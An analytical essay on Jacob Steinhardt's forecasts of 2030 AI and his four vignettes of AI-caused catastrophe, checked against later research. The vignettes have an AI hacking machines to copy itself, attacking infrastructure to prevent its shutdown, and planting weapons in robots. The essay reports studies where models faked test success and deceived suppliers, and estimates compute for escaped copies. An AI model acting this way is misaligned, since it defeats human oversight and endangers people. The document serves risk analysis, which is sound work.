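# Jacob Steinhardt's "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives" and the use of scenarios to analyse AI risk

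## The AI system that the vignettes assume

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also publishes forecasts about AI. In November 2023 he posted "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives", which contains four vignettes, or short, concrete stories, of how a future AI system could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the permanent loss of key infrastructure. The vignettes are based on a numerical forecast he had made five months earlier, much of which can be checked by late 2026.

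The vignettes were the third of four linked posts. "What will GPT-2030 look like?", from June 2023, describes the AI system they assume. "Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse", from October, explains why such a system would be hard to control and introduces unwanted drives, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody built in and that push towards a harmful result. The vignettes followed on 10 November, and in December Steinhardt wrote about the historical record of catastrophes.

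Misalignment means that an AI system behaves against its developers' intentions even when they try to control it, for example by breaking into strangers' computers to finish a job its user thought harmless. Misuse means that people use an AI system for harmful ends, as when terrorists get a model to help them design a virus. A misused model may be working exactly as its developers built it.

### Forecasting by rate of change

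GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, surprised many people. Steinhardt had already been surprised by Minerva, an earlier model that did far better at mathematics than he or many competitive forecasters expected. He blamed zeroth-order forecasting, his term for looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. In a fast-moving field, this produces forecasts that are too low. First-order forecasting means measuring how fast things have been improving, projecting that rate forward, and then considering what might slow it down or speed it up. For example, the best score on a benchmark of competition mathematics rose by more than 30 points in one year, to Minerva's 50%. A forecast of 55% or 60% for the following year would feel sensible, but it would ignore that rise, which is the most useful fact available.

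Steinhardt applied the method to "GPT2030", his name for a hypothetical large model with the abilities, speed and computing resources projected for 2030. He forecast five properties.

| Property | Median forecast for 2030 | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Superhuman at some tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly protein engineering | No range given |
| Speed | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
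| Volume of work | 1.8 million human-years | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Learning | 2,500 human-years a day, pooled across copies | No range given |
| Kinds of data | Possibly molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images and brain scans, besides text and ordinary images | No range given |

He warned that the ranges were probably too narrow, since they cover only the main line of development.

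The figure of 1.8 million years looks the most outlandish, and Steinhardt gives the most arithmetic for it. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it once, and whoever trained it still has the chips afterwards. So Steinhardt asked how much work a model could do with the amount of computation used to train it. He started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A forward pass, the calculation that produces one token (a word or part of one), takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same computation would be enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ passes. Steinhardt put human thinking at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, a person would need 1.8 billion minutes, or roughly 3,400 years, to think 9 × 10¹¹ tokens.

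For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the geometric mean of a projection from more than 500 past models (4.7 × 10²⁸) and one from the forecasting site Metaculus (2.3 × 10²⁷). This is about 33,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The amount of work the system can do grows more slowly than the training compute, because a bigger model also needs more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training compute between model size and amount of data, both grow with the square root of the compute. The compute needed per token therefore rises about 180-fold, and so does the number of tokens that the training compute could process. This raises the total from 3,400 years of work to 620,000. By the same rule, GPT-3 was also four times too large for its training compute, and correcting for this raises the total to 2.5 million years.

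If high-quality text ran out and nothing could replace it, the 180-fold growth would shrink to 8-fold. If developers filled the gap with model-generated text, which takes more computation to produce, growth could reach 300-fold. Steinhardt chose a range of 12-fold to 200-fold, with a central value of 100, and estimated 1.8 million years. But 3,400 × 4 × 100 is nearer 1.4 million. His low estimate of 400,000 years is also off, since a 12-fold increase gives about 160,000. Neither error matters much in an estimate whose range spans a factor of 25, but "one or two million" would be a fairer summary.

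Spreading one copy's calculations over more chips makes that copy k² times faster but cuts the hardware's total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, a copy running at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, and the hardware would do a fifth as much work. The number of copies falls by a factor of k³, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Steinhardt first gave 360,000, but corrected this after Tom Davidson, who models the pace of AI progress, pointed out that so many copies at that speed would need more computation than the hardware could supply.

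The learning estimate is simpler. All copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so developers can average what each copy learns and give it to all the others. A million copies learning at human speed for a day add up to a million days of learning, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500 years. One reader objected that a person with 2,500 years to study would look for gaps in their own knowledge, while a chatbot learns from whatever its users ask. The objection seems right, because the figure measures only the amount of experience, and much of that experience would be repetitive.

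### What GPT2030 lacked

Steinhardt named three obstacles to using this workforce. Its skills would be uneven, and it would fail at some things people find easy. Experiments would still take time and money, however fast the model ran. The model would also need supervision. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and his "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 could run for "several human-equivalent days" before someone had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours.

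He used these limits to predict which jobs would change most, and put mathematics first because it needs no laboratory and a proof can be checked. In machine learning, he expected GPT2030 to run experiments and write them up, while graduate students and scientists chose the direction and judged the results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, praised the post but said it left out misalignment. Steinhardt had discussed faster research and misuse, but not whether a system like this might itself turn against people. Kokotajlo also argued that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, then a weaker model in 2027 should already speed it up substantially, so a system with GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030.

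The October and November posts took up the first point. For the vignettes, Steinhardt also needed a stronger system, since a model that loses its way after a few days is unlikely to bring down civilisation. He added human-level planning, decision-making and world-modelling (keeping an accurate picture of how the world works and how it will respond), and called the result GPT2030++. He justified the addition on the grounds that everything else on the list was at or beyond human level, while this one required "merely" human performance. His median date for a system at least this capable was 2035, five years later than the vignettes' title suggests.

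### The forecast against late 2026

AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than forecast. In 2023 the Metaculus median for an AI winning gold was 2028, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. A year later, Agence France-Presse reported perfect scores by two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Steinhardt's own forecast was about research mathematics. He gave even odds that GPT2030 would solve more of five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median mathematician at the University of California, San Diego, and do it faster than most. The Olympiad scores support this forecast but don't confirm it, because contest problems are written for school students to solve in a few hours.

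In 2023, the AI researcher Xuan doubted the forecast of superhuman abilities because experiments had found that transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, learn shortcuts where a general method is needed. If this is a limitation, it did not prevent AI from reaching gold-medal olympiad scores two years later.

Models also reached the forecast raw speed early. Five times human speed is about 2,500 tokens a minute. Tracking data kept by the researcher Fabien Roger showed a preview version of GPT-4 producing around 3,000 soon after its release in November 2023, though it later slowed to about 1,200. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so tokens per minute are a weak guide to how quickly they finish a job.

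Training compute appears on course to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. Steady growth from GPT-3 to that level would put it at roughly 3 × 10²⁶ about now. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, though developers seldom publish these figures. Reaching 10²⁸ would take another twentyfold increase, so the trend could still break.

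How long a model can work unaided is much harder to score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the leading model's time horizon at about five hours in January and its successor's, weeks later, at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had guessed that the figure would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March that already looked too low. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Taken at face value, the announcement means that AI reached the "several days"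 Steinhardt gives for 2030 four years early.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this picture. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete with what OpenAI and Google had measured in their own daily work. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, extrapolating the benchmark gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, nevertheless reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though they failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running models.

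The two OpenAI numbers are compatible, because an agent can complete nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still be reliable only on very short ones. Steinhardt's forecast was about how long a model runs before somebody has to intervene. That seems closer to the stricter standard, by which "several days" is still a long way off. On well-specified tasks where failure does little harm, the forecast has already come true. Extrapolating between these two cases is risky because the time scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

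Some of the forecast cannot be judged yet. There is no public measurement to compare with its figure of 2,500 years of learning a day. Steinhardt also guessed that developers would choose to train models on unfamiliar kinds of data. Separate tests are needed for the interesting part of that guess, that a model might understand stars or genes better than it handles ordinary physical tasks. He also gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself, and that question will not be settled for years.

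### AI research, and the date of GPT2030++

Steinhardt's 2030 forecast for the division of labour in machine learning also came true early, since it is close to how OpenAI described its own laboratory in September 2026. Agents write code and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company estimated its agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

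Current models are weakest at judgement, which is a large part of what GPT2030++ adds. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and thought full automation of AI research unlikely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real, ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

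Kokotajlo's point about dates has turned out to matter more than any of the five properties. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate.

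Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August, its members Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed, but they changed a great deal after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would have to plan and decide at least as well as people do, so it would have all the abilities that GPT2030++ adds, and more. If they are right, Steinhardt's 2035 was about seven years too late.

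That "if" depends heavily on one estimate about one company. The forecasters take METR's figures to imply that progress in AI is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. They concluded that the model had been too cautious, but the new estimate may instead be too high, as Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest. Even so, 2035 now looks late as a median, because the research speed-up that Kokotajlo said was missing from the forecast has begun, whatever its size.

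## The four vignettes and the drives behind them

GPT2030++ would be able to do enormous damage, but a scenario also needs a reason for it to do so. In three of the four vignettes, the reason is an unwanted drive.

### What a drive is

Steinhardt (2023), in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. Hunger is a drive, which a full stomach or a decision to fast can counteract. A chatbot's helpfulness is also a drive, which its training to avoid harm counteracts. Stating a false claim is only a behaviour, but a chatbot that keeps trying to convince a user who doubts the claim has an unwanted drive. Steinhardt cares about the difference because drives persist and may resist attempts to correct them. He prefers the word to "goal" because a system can have large effects without aiming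 at anything, like a bull in a china shop.

One source of unwanted drives is reward hacking, in which a model pursues the score its developers set at the expense of what they intended. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a neural network to maximise the speed of traffic on a highway. It blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but made traffic worse overall. This cheat depended on the network's ability to block ramps. Steinhardt infers from such cases that each new ability may give a model a new way to cheat, so reward hacking should get worse as models improve.

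Drives can also come from skills that a model learns in training and then applies where they do harm, even when this earns no reward. Cats evolved to hunt for food, but well-fed cats still kill birds. Steinhardt's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to persuade a user in 2023 that the year was 2022 and became manipulative when the user disagreed. He suggests that a useful tendency to correct misinformation had combined with examples of manipulation in Sydney's training text, though one conversation can't confirm this.

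Most drives ought to limit themselves. Developers train a model on many different tasks, and a drive that took over its behaviour would spoil its performance on most of them, so the model should learn to rein the drive in. Steinhardt lists three exceptions:

- A drive may be useful so widely that training never penalises it, such as a drive to understand the world or to convince people of the model's good intentions.
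- Later training on a narrower set of tasks may remove a limit that earlier training imposed.
- A drive that seldom activates may escape correction if it helped whenever it did. For example, a drive to stop harmful information from spreading could help a model refuse dangerous requests in training, and then lead it to threaten users after release.

A drive without limits is dangerous because money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any aim. Steinhardt follows the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in calling these convergent instrumental subgoals. Even a system that pursued only new facts about physics could use money and computing power to build apparatus and run more calculations. A system can have a drive and do damage without planning, but it will seek resources only if it can foresee that they will help. The argument therefore applies only to drives in systems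 that plan, which is one reason the vignettes need the planning ability that Steinhardt added to GPT2030.

### The four stories

Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023) opens with a model that developers have trained to look up information that helps with a task, but only when a user asks for it or the request implies it. The model acquires a drive to gather information. A curious user makes a harmless request for everything it can find about physics. The model stops after five or ten facts, but the user gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for several weeks. Because a language model produces each new step by continuing the text so far, the long record of gathering information strengthens the drive until it overrides the safety training. To gather facts faster, the model breaks into enough computers to run thousands of copies of itself. It also breaks into cameras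 and message servers. It then infers that people will shut it down once they notice, and attacks power grids, communications and defence systems to prevent this. Steinhardt leaves the ending open. He thinks humanity is resilient but is not confident that it would survive.

This story doesn't rely on any of his three exceptions. Training had limited the drive, since the model stopped after a few facts, and the user's loop removed the limit after release.

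The business vignette takes place over months to years. AI systems earn so much money that companies also let them make business decisions. The companies train the systems to obey the law, but each company gains by operating as close to the legal limit as it can, so owners make their systems as ruthless as they can without causing obvious trouble. The systems acquire drives to earn money, weaken competitors, get around rules and persuade people that they are good. One company makes its system too ruthless, and the system plans to eliminate every competitor. It invests in robotics and manufacturing until household robots are cheap, and hides in each one a way to turn it into a weapon. Once people have bought hundreds of millions of them, the robots outnumber the American and Chinese militaries by more than ten to one. The system eliminates the rival firms, treats anyone who resists as another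 competitor, and takes most of the world's resources to earn more money. The owners wanted a drive for profit, but training for ruthless business removed limits that broader training had imposed, and the drive became stronger than they wanted.

In the cyberattack vignette, a government uses AI to attack one clearly defined target, in an operation similar to North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The model runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into, and the attackers train it to make smaller versions that fit weaker machines. This training gives it drives to copy itself and to gain computing power. It also has limits that confine it to the target, but shrinking the model damages those limits in some copies. Those copies spread further and soon outnumber the rest. They infect a large fraction of the world's computers and phones and keep finding new ways in, so every attempt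 to rebuild fails and people permanently lose the use of digital devices.

The process resembles natural selection and doesn't require any copy to plan a takeover. It is also a clear case of misuse making misalignment worse. Steinhardt had argued in October that people who use AI for attacks push it towards aggression and take fewer precautions, and that some of the largest risks come from this combination.

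In the virus vignette, terrorists steal a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, and recruit a few biologists. The work is slow because the group is small and has to avoid detection, but the model helps when the biologists get stuck. After two years, the group has a virus deadlier than natural ones and threatens to release it. Steinhardt thinks that even if it killed only 20% of people, society might not recover. The model in this story has no unwanted drive and does what its malicious users ask, so the title "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives" fits only the other three vignettes.

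| Vignette | Who starts it | Drive | Time span | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics facts | A curious user | To acquire information | Weeks | Attacks on infrastructure, and a conflict that humanity might lose |
| Business | Competing companies | To earn money and weaken competitors | Months to years | One AI system holds most of the world's resources |
| Cyberattack | A government | To copy itself and gain computing power | Not stated | Permanent loss of digital devices |
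| Virus | Terrorists | None | Two years to make the virus | Deaths of a large share of humanity |

### Objections to the physics vignette

Readers who commented on the post mostly attacked the physics story. One argued that hundreds of millions of other users would average out the effect of a single user's requests. This assumes that those requests changed the model for everybody, but in the story the model's weights don't change. The drive takes over within one long run because of the text accumulated in that run, so everybody else's copy is unaffected.

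The same reader pointed out that if one user can cause this, a hundred million users would cause perhaps ten thousand similar incidents at the same time. This seems right, and it is a problem for a scenario in which one system takes the world by surprise. People would have been leaving weaker models running in loops for years beforehand, and some of those models would have misbehaved clumsily enough for developers to notice. The danger remains, but it depends on whether abilities improve slowly enough for the clumsy incidents to come first.

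Steinhardt explains the model's behaviour by its tendency to continue a pattern, but in the next sentence the model hacks into computers, which it has not done before. Another reader saw a tension here, since a habit explains more of the same behaviour, not a new method. One possible answer is that the model is continuing to pursue the same aim, and a system that plans well will find new means to it. But then we can't tell from its past behaviour which aim that is. After weeks of lawful searching, "look things up without breaking in anywhere" fits that behaviour at least as well as "get information by any means".

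There is more experimental evidence that models fall into habits than that they invent new drives. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. They told the agents either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, then sent them news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. All four models strayed from their instructions to some degree, though the best followed them almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. The straying correlated with a tendency to copy earlier patterns, which grew as the context got longer.

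Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which hardly strayed from their goal over 30 rounds of trading. The researchers then had these models take over a fund that an older model, GPT-4o mini, had steered off course for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally took it further off course, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently brought it back on course.

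In some models, a long record can outweigh the instructions, as the vignette requires. But the result looked more like inertia than obsession. In another version of the test, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for a time, as instructed, before the goal changed to profit and newer models took over. Most of them put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the green ones the fund already held. This is much weaker behaviour than looking for better ways to achieve the old goal, and the runs lasted dozens of steps, while the vignette covers weeks.

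Another commenter found it very implausible that a single system could threaten the world, and asked how a system working through copies of itself would stop some of them from going astray and exposing it. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they may be easier to coordinate than people. Some copies do go astray in Steinhardt's cyberattack vignette, but the loss of control makes that disaster worse. The commenter's point about detection is stronger, because the physics vignette needs thousands of copies to stay hidden until the attack, and any copy that misbehaves early could expose the rest. The commenter thought it more likely that people would willingly hand economic power to AI agents over some years, and that the agents would use it together to gain political power. This scenario is close to the business vignette, parts of which researchers can already test.

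### Evidence from training and competition

Researchers can easily produce reward hacking, but it doesn't always lead to broader misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov studied what else two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned when they learned to cheat. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores, on coding tasks where cheating could raise the score. Both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it replaced a program that the tests relied on with a dummy that always reported success, a trick the researchers hadn't foreseen. The cheating spread to unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test, though on many of them the models tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. The models showed almost no misconduct on six wider tests, which covered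 behaviour such as sabotage and helping malicious users, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and at most a slight preference for using them. By Steinhardt's definition this is barely a drive, because it lacks persistence. But the result may depend on the kind of training. The same two models became broadly misaligned when the researchers repeated an earlier experiment with insecure code, in which they trained the models to imitate examples. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have made the models seek reward more consistently.

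*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* offers some evidence for the opposite view, that reinforcing fairly harmless cheating leads models to cheat in other contexts. In some of its tasks, a model could cheat only by causing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated successfully on more than half of these tasks, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on fewer than 10%, possibly because they recognised that they were being tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and weaker model, was also below 10%. These rates don't show the steady worsening with ability that Steinhardt expected.

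The pressure in the business vignette comes from competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) imitated this competition with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers chose between the texts, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning ones. Misbehaviour, such as false product claims and disinformation, rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, even though they had instructed the models to be truthful.

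The percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% of Qwen's posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

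Even so, the overall direction of the results supports Steinhardt, because nobody asked the models for falsehoods and selecting for popularity usually produced more of them. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales was not just an artifact of the simulated customers. The experiment can't show that the models had a drive, though, because each wrote single messages and had no opportunity to persist in anything.

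AI agents that run a business do have that opportunity. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Sizov (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals in the same round of tests to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then cut its own price to $2.14. When Opus matched the cut, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but management never intervened in anything.

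In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. That policy is about as close as any of this evidence comes to a coherent pattern of unwanted behaviour. But the models were instructed to make as much money as possible, in a simulation where misconduct had few consequences. They may have been following a one-sided instruction rather than acting on a drive instilled by training.

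Models given real money have behaved both badly and incompetently. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in fake invoices, and earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. One would not expect this from models with an overriding drive to make money.

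Andon Labs ran a similar test with newer models, under rules that forbade unsolicited messages to customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The business vignette requires a system that is both ruthless and extremely good at business. These models are nowhere near that good at business, though a few days of trading can't rule out a plan that takes years.

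## How Steinhardt tested whether the scenarios were feasible

The scenarios assume a far more capable system than those that have run vending machines so far. To test whether even GPT2030++ could carry them out, Steinhardt estimated how much computing power it would need and asked specialists about the scenarios' weak points. He gave each scenario a probability between 3% and 20%.

### What the probabilities mean

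Each figure is the chance that "something like" the scenario is possible at all, given a system at least as capable as GPT2030++. "Something like it" covers the general type of risk, because any exact sequence of events is very unlikely. For a catastrophe to happen, a system must also attempt it and succeed:

P(catastrophe) = P(feasible) × P(attempt, if feasible) × P(success, if feasible and attempted)

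Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, there is a 50% chance that a system attempts it, and an attempt has a 20% chance of success. The chance of catastrophe is then 1%. These numbers are invented, and Steinhardt gave none for the chance of an attempt or the chance that it succeeds.

Feasibility depends on facts that are much the same for every attempt, such as how secure the world's computers are. If those facts rule a scenario out, every attempt will fail, but otherwise each further attempt adds to the danger. More attempts can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe, but never above the probability that the scenario is feasible.

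Steinhardt did not combine the four probabilities, so the following arithmetic is not his. If the scenarios were independent, the chance that at least one is feasible would be about 11% (1 − 0.97⁴) at 3% each and about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) at 20% each. If the scenarios were either all feasible or all infeasible, that chance would be 3% to 20%.

The physics and cyberattack scenarios are linked because both need an AI system that can break into large numbers of computers and run on them, so security good enough to prevent this would rule out both. Treating these two as a single scenario and the others as independent gives a range of about 9% to 49%. The link is imperfect because the physics scenario needs thousands of full-sized copies, while the cyberattack scenario can use much smaller ones but has to infect a large fraction of the world's devices.

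### The computing estimate

In the physics vignette, the model does 50 years (about 2,600 weeks) of thinking in a week, which takes about 2,600 copies working at human speed. Steinhardt assumed that GPT2030++ would need at most 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a token, 100 times his figure for GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a model that large would take 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-4 did, which would have cost about $1 trillion at the prices OpenAI paid. He therefore considered 10¹⁴ FLOP a safe upper limit, and his median forecast was 1.6 × 10¹³.

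Steinhardt estimated that humans think at four tokens a second. A copy running at that speed needs 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is enough for 2,500 copies. In June he had used a speed of 500 tokens a minute, or about eight a second, which would halve the number of copies. The inconsistency matters little, because combining the June speed with his median forecast for the compute needed per token gives about 7,500 copies.

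Steinhardt assumed that the model could not break into the biggest data centres, whose owners guard and monitor them heavily. He looked instead at smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In 2023 it had at least 3,500 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and 30% of them would have supplied 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He expected 1% of the chips in a larger future data centre to be enough.

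Networks of hacked consumer machines look much less feasible. Most of these machines are too small to run one copy, so several would have to share the work and keep exchanging data. Steinhardt estimated that this would make them about 1,000 times less efficient, which raises the target to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Assuming ten million machines with the consumer chips he expected by 2030, his largest estimate for such a network was 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about a tenth of the target. He thought that a bigger network, smaller copies or more efficient software might make up the difference, but he considered the data-centre route more likely.

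The vignettes also assume that each copy thinks five times as fast as a person. At that speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would run only 500 copies, though the total work done would be the same. One reader asked why Steinhardt had stopped at five, since his June post had argued that a model could go much faster. Steinhardt replied that this would be a poor trade with only a couple of thousand copies, because making each copy another four times faster would leave an eighth as many. He also suspected that such speed-ups would be harder to achieve on hardware the model did not control.

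Data centres have grown much larger since then. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s by March 2026. Steinhardt expected that one per cent of a future data centre would be enough, and one per cent of the Denton site already would be. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. The table converts these figures at Steinhardt's rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100.

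| Hardware | FLOP/s | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's target | 10¹⁸ | 2,500 |
| CoreWeave in 2023, at least | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8,750 |
| Ten million hacked consumer machines | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 225, after the loss of efficiency |
| CoreWeave's Denton site, March 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 325,000 |
| Colossus 2, projected for July 2026 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.75 million |

Steinhardt estimated the world's total computing power in 2023 at about 10²² FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, AI chips alone had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Operators can also run more AI agents on the same amount of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year,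 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

All this makes the data-centre route easier in theory, because a model would need a smaller share of any one site. But a model that took 1% of a closely monitored data centre might still get caught. The extra chips don't make the consumer route easier, since they are not in people's homes.

### What the experts doubted

Steinhardt consulted two biologists about the virus scenario. They thought it was potentially possible but leaned towards thinking the exact story was infeasible. Drug designers usually have to test and revise their products on people, which the terrorists could not do, so even an excellent understanding of biological theory might not be enough. Steinhardt also noted that laboratories that can design new organisms took years to build up their equipment and unwritten practical knowledge, and that a small group might fail to match them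 or might infect itself by accident.

The biologists did think that other scenarios, which Steinhardt deliberately left out, could more easily lead to a virus that killed 1% to 10% of the world's population, or 80 to 800 million people. This is below the 20% at which Steinhardt suggested society might fail to recover, so a more feasible attack might not be a catastrophe by his definition.

For the physics and cyberattack scenarios, Steinhardt spoke to a computer security researcher and a couple of engineers who build large computer systems. The security researcher was very unsure how many machines an attack could infect. The Slammer worm, a self-spreading program from 2003, infected a great many very quickly, but security has generally improved since. Infecting a large fraction of the world's computers might now be impossible, or a strong enough attacker might still manage it.

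The engineers were more definite. They thought it would be very difficult to run a large model on hacked consumer machines, and estimated that doing so would be around 1,000 times less efficient. One added that each token might take a second or more. This is a serious problem for the physics vignette, where the model outpaces its human opponents, because at one token a second it would think four to eight times more slowly than they do. The engineers found data centres more plausible, especially if many smaller ones acquire large numbers of AI chips. That may be happening. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The rest was elsewhere, though some of it may be in large sites that Epoch AI had not yet added.

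Steinhardt moderately lowered his probability of catastrophe after looking into these details, because hacking and biological weapons both turned out to be harder than he had expected. He had also rejected some simpler scenarios because people could easily stop them. In the physics vignette, for example, the model could have taken over its own data centre and run millions of copies, but he thought the safeguards there would probably expose it.

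### The ranking

Steinhardt judged the business and cyberattack scenarios most plausible, followed by the physics scenario and then the virus scenario. The top two combine misuse with misalignment, which he took as support for his earlier argument that misuse makes misalignment worse. The physics scenario involves only misalignment and the virus scenario only misuse, so he concluded that solving one of the two problems is probably not enough.

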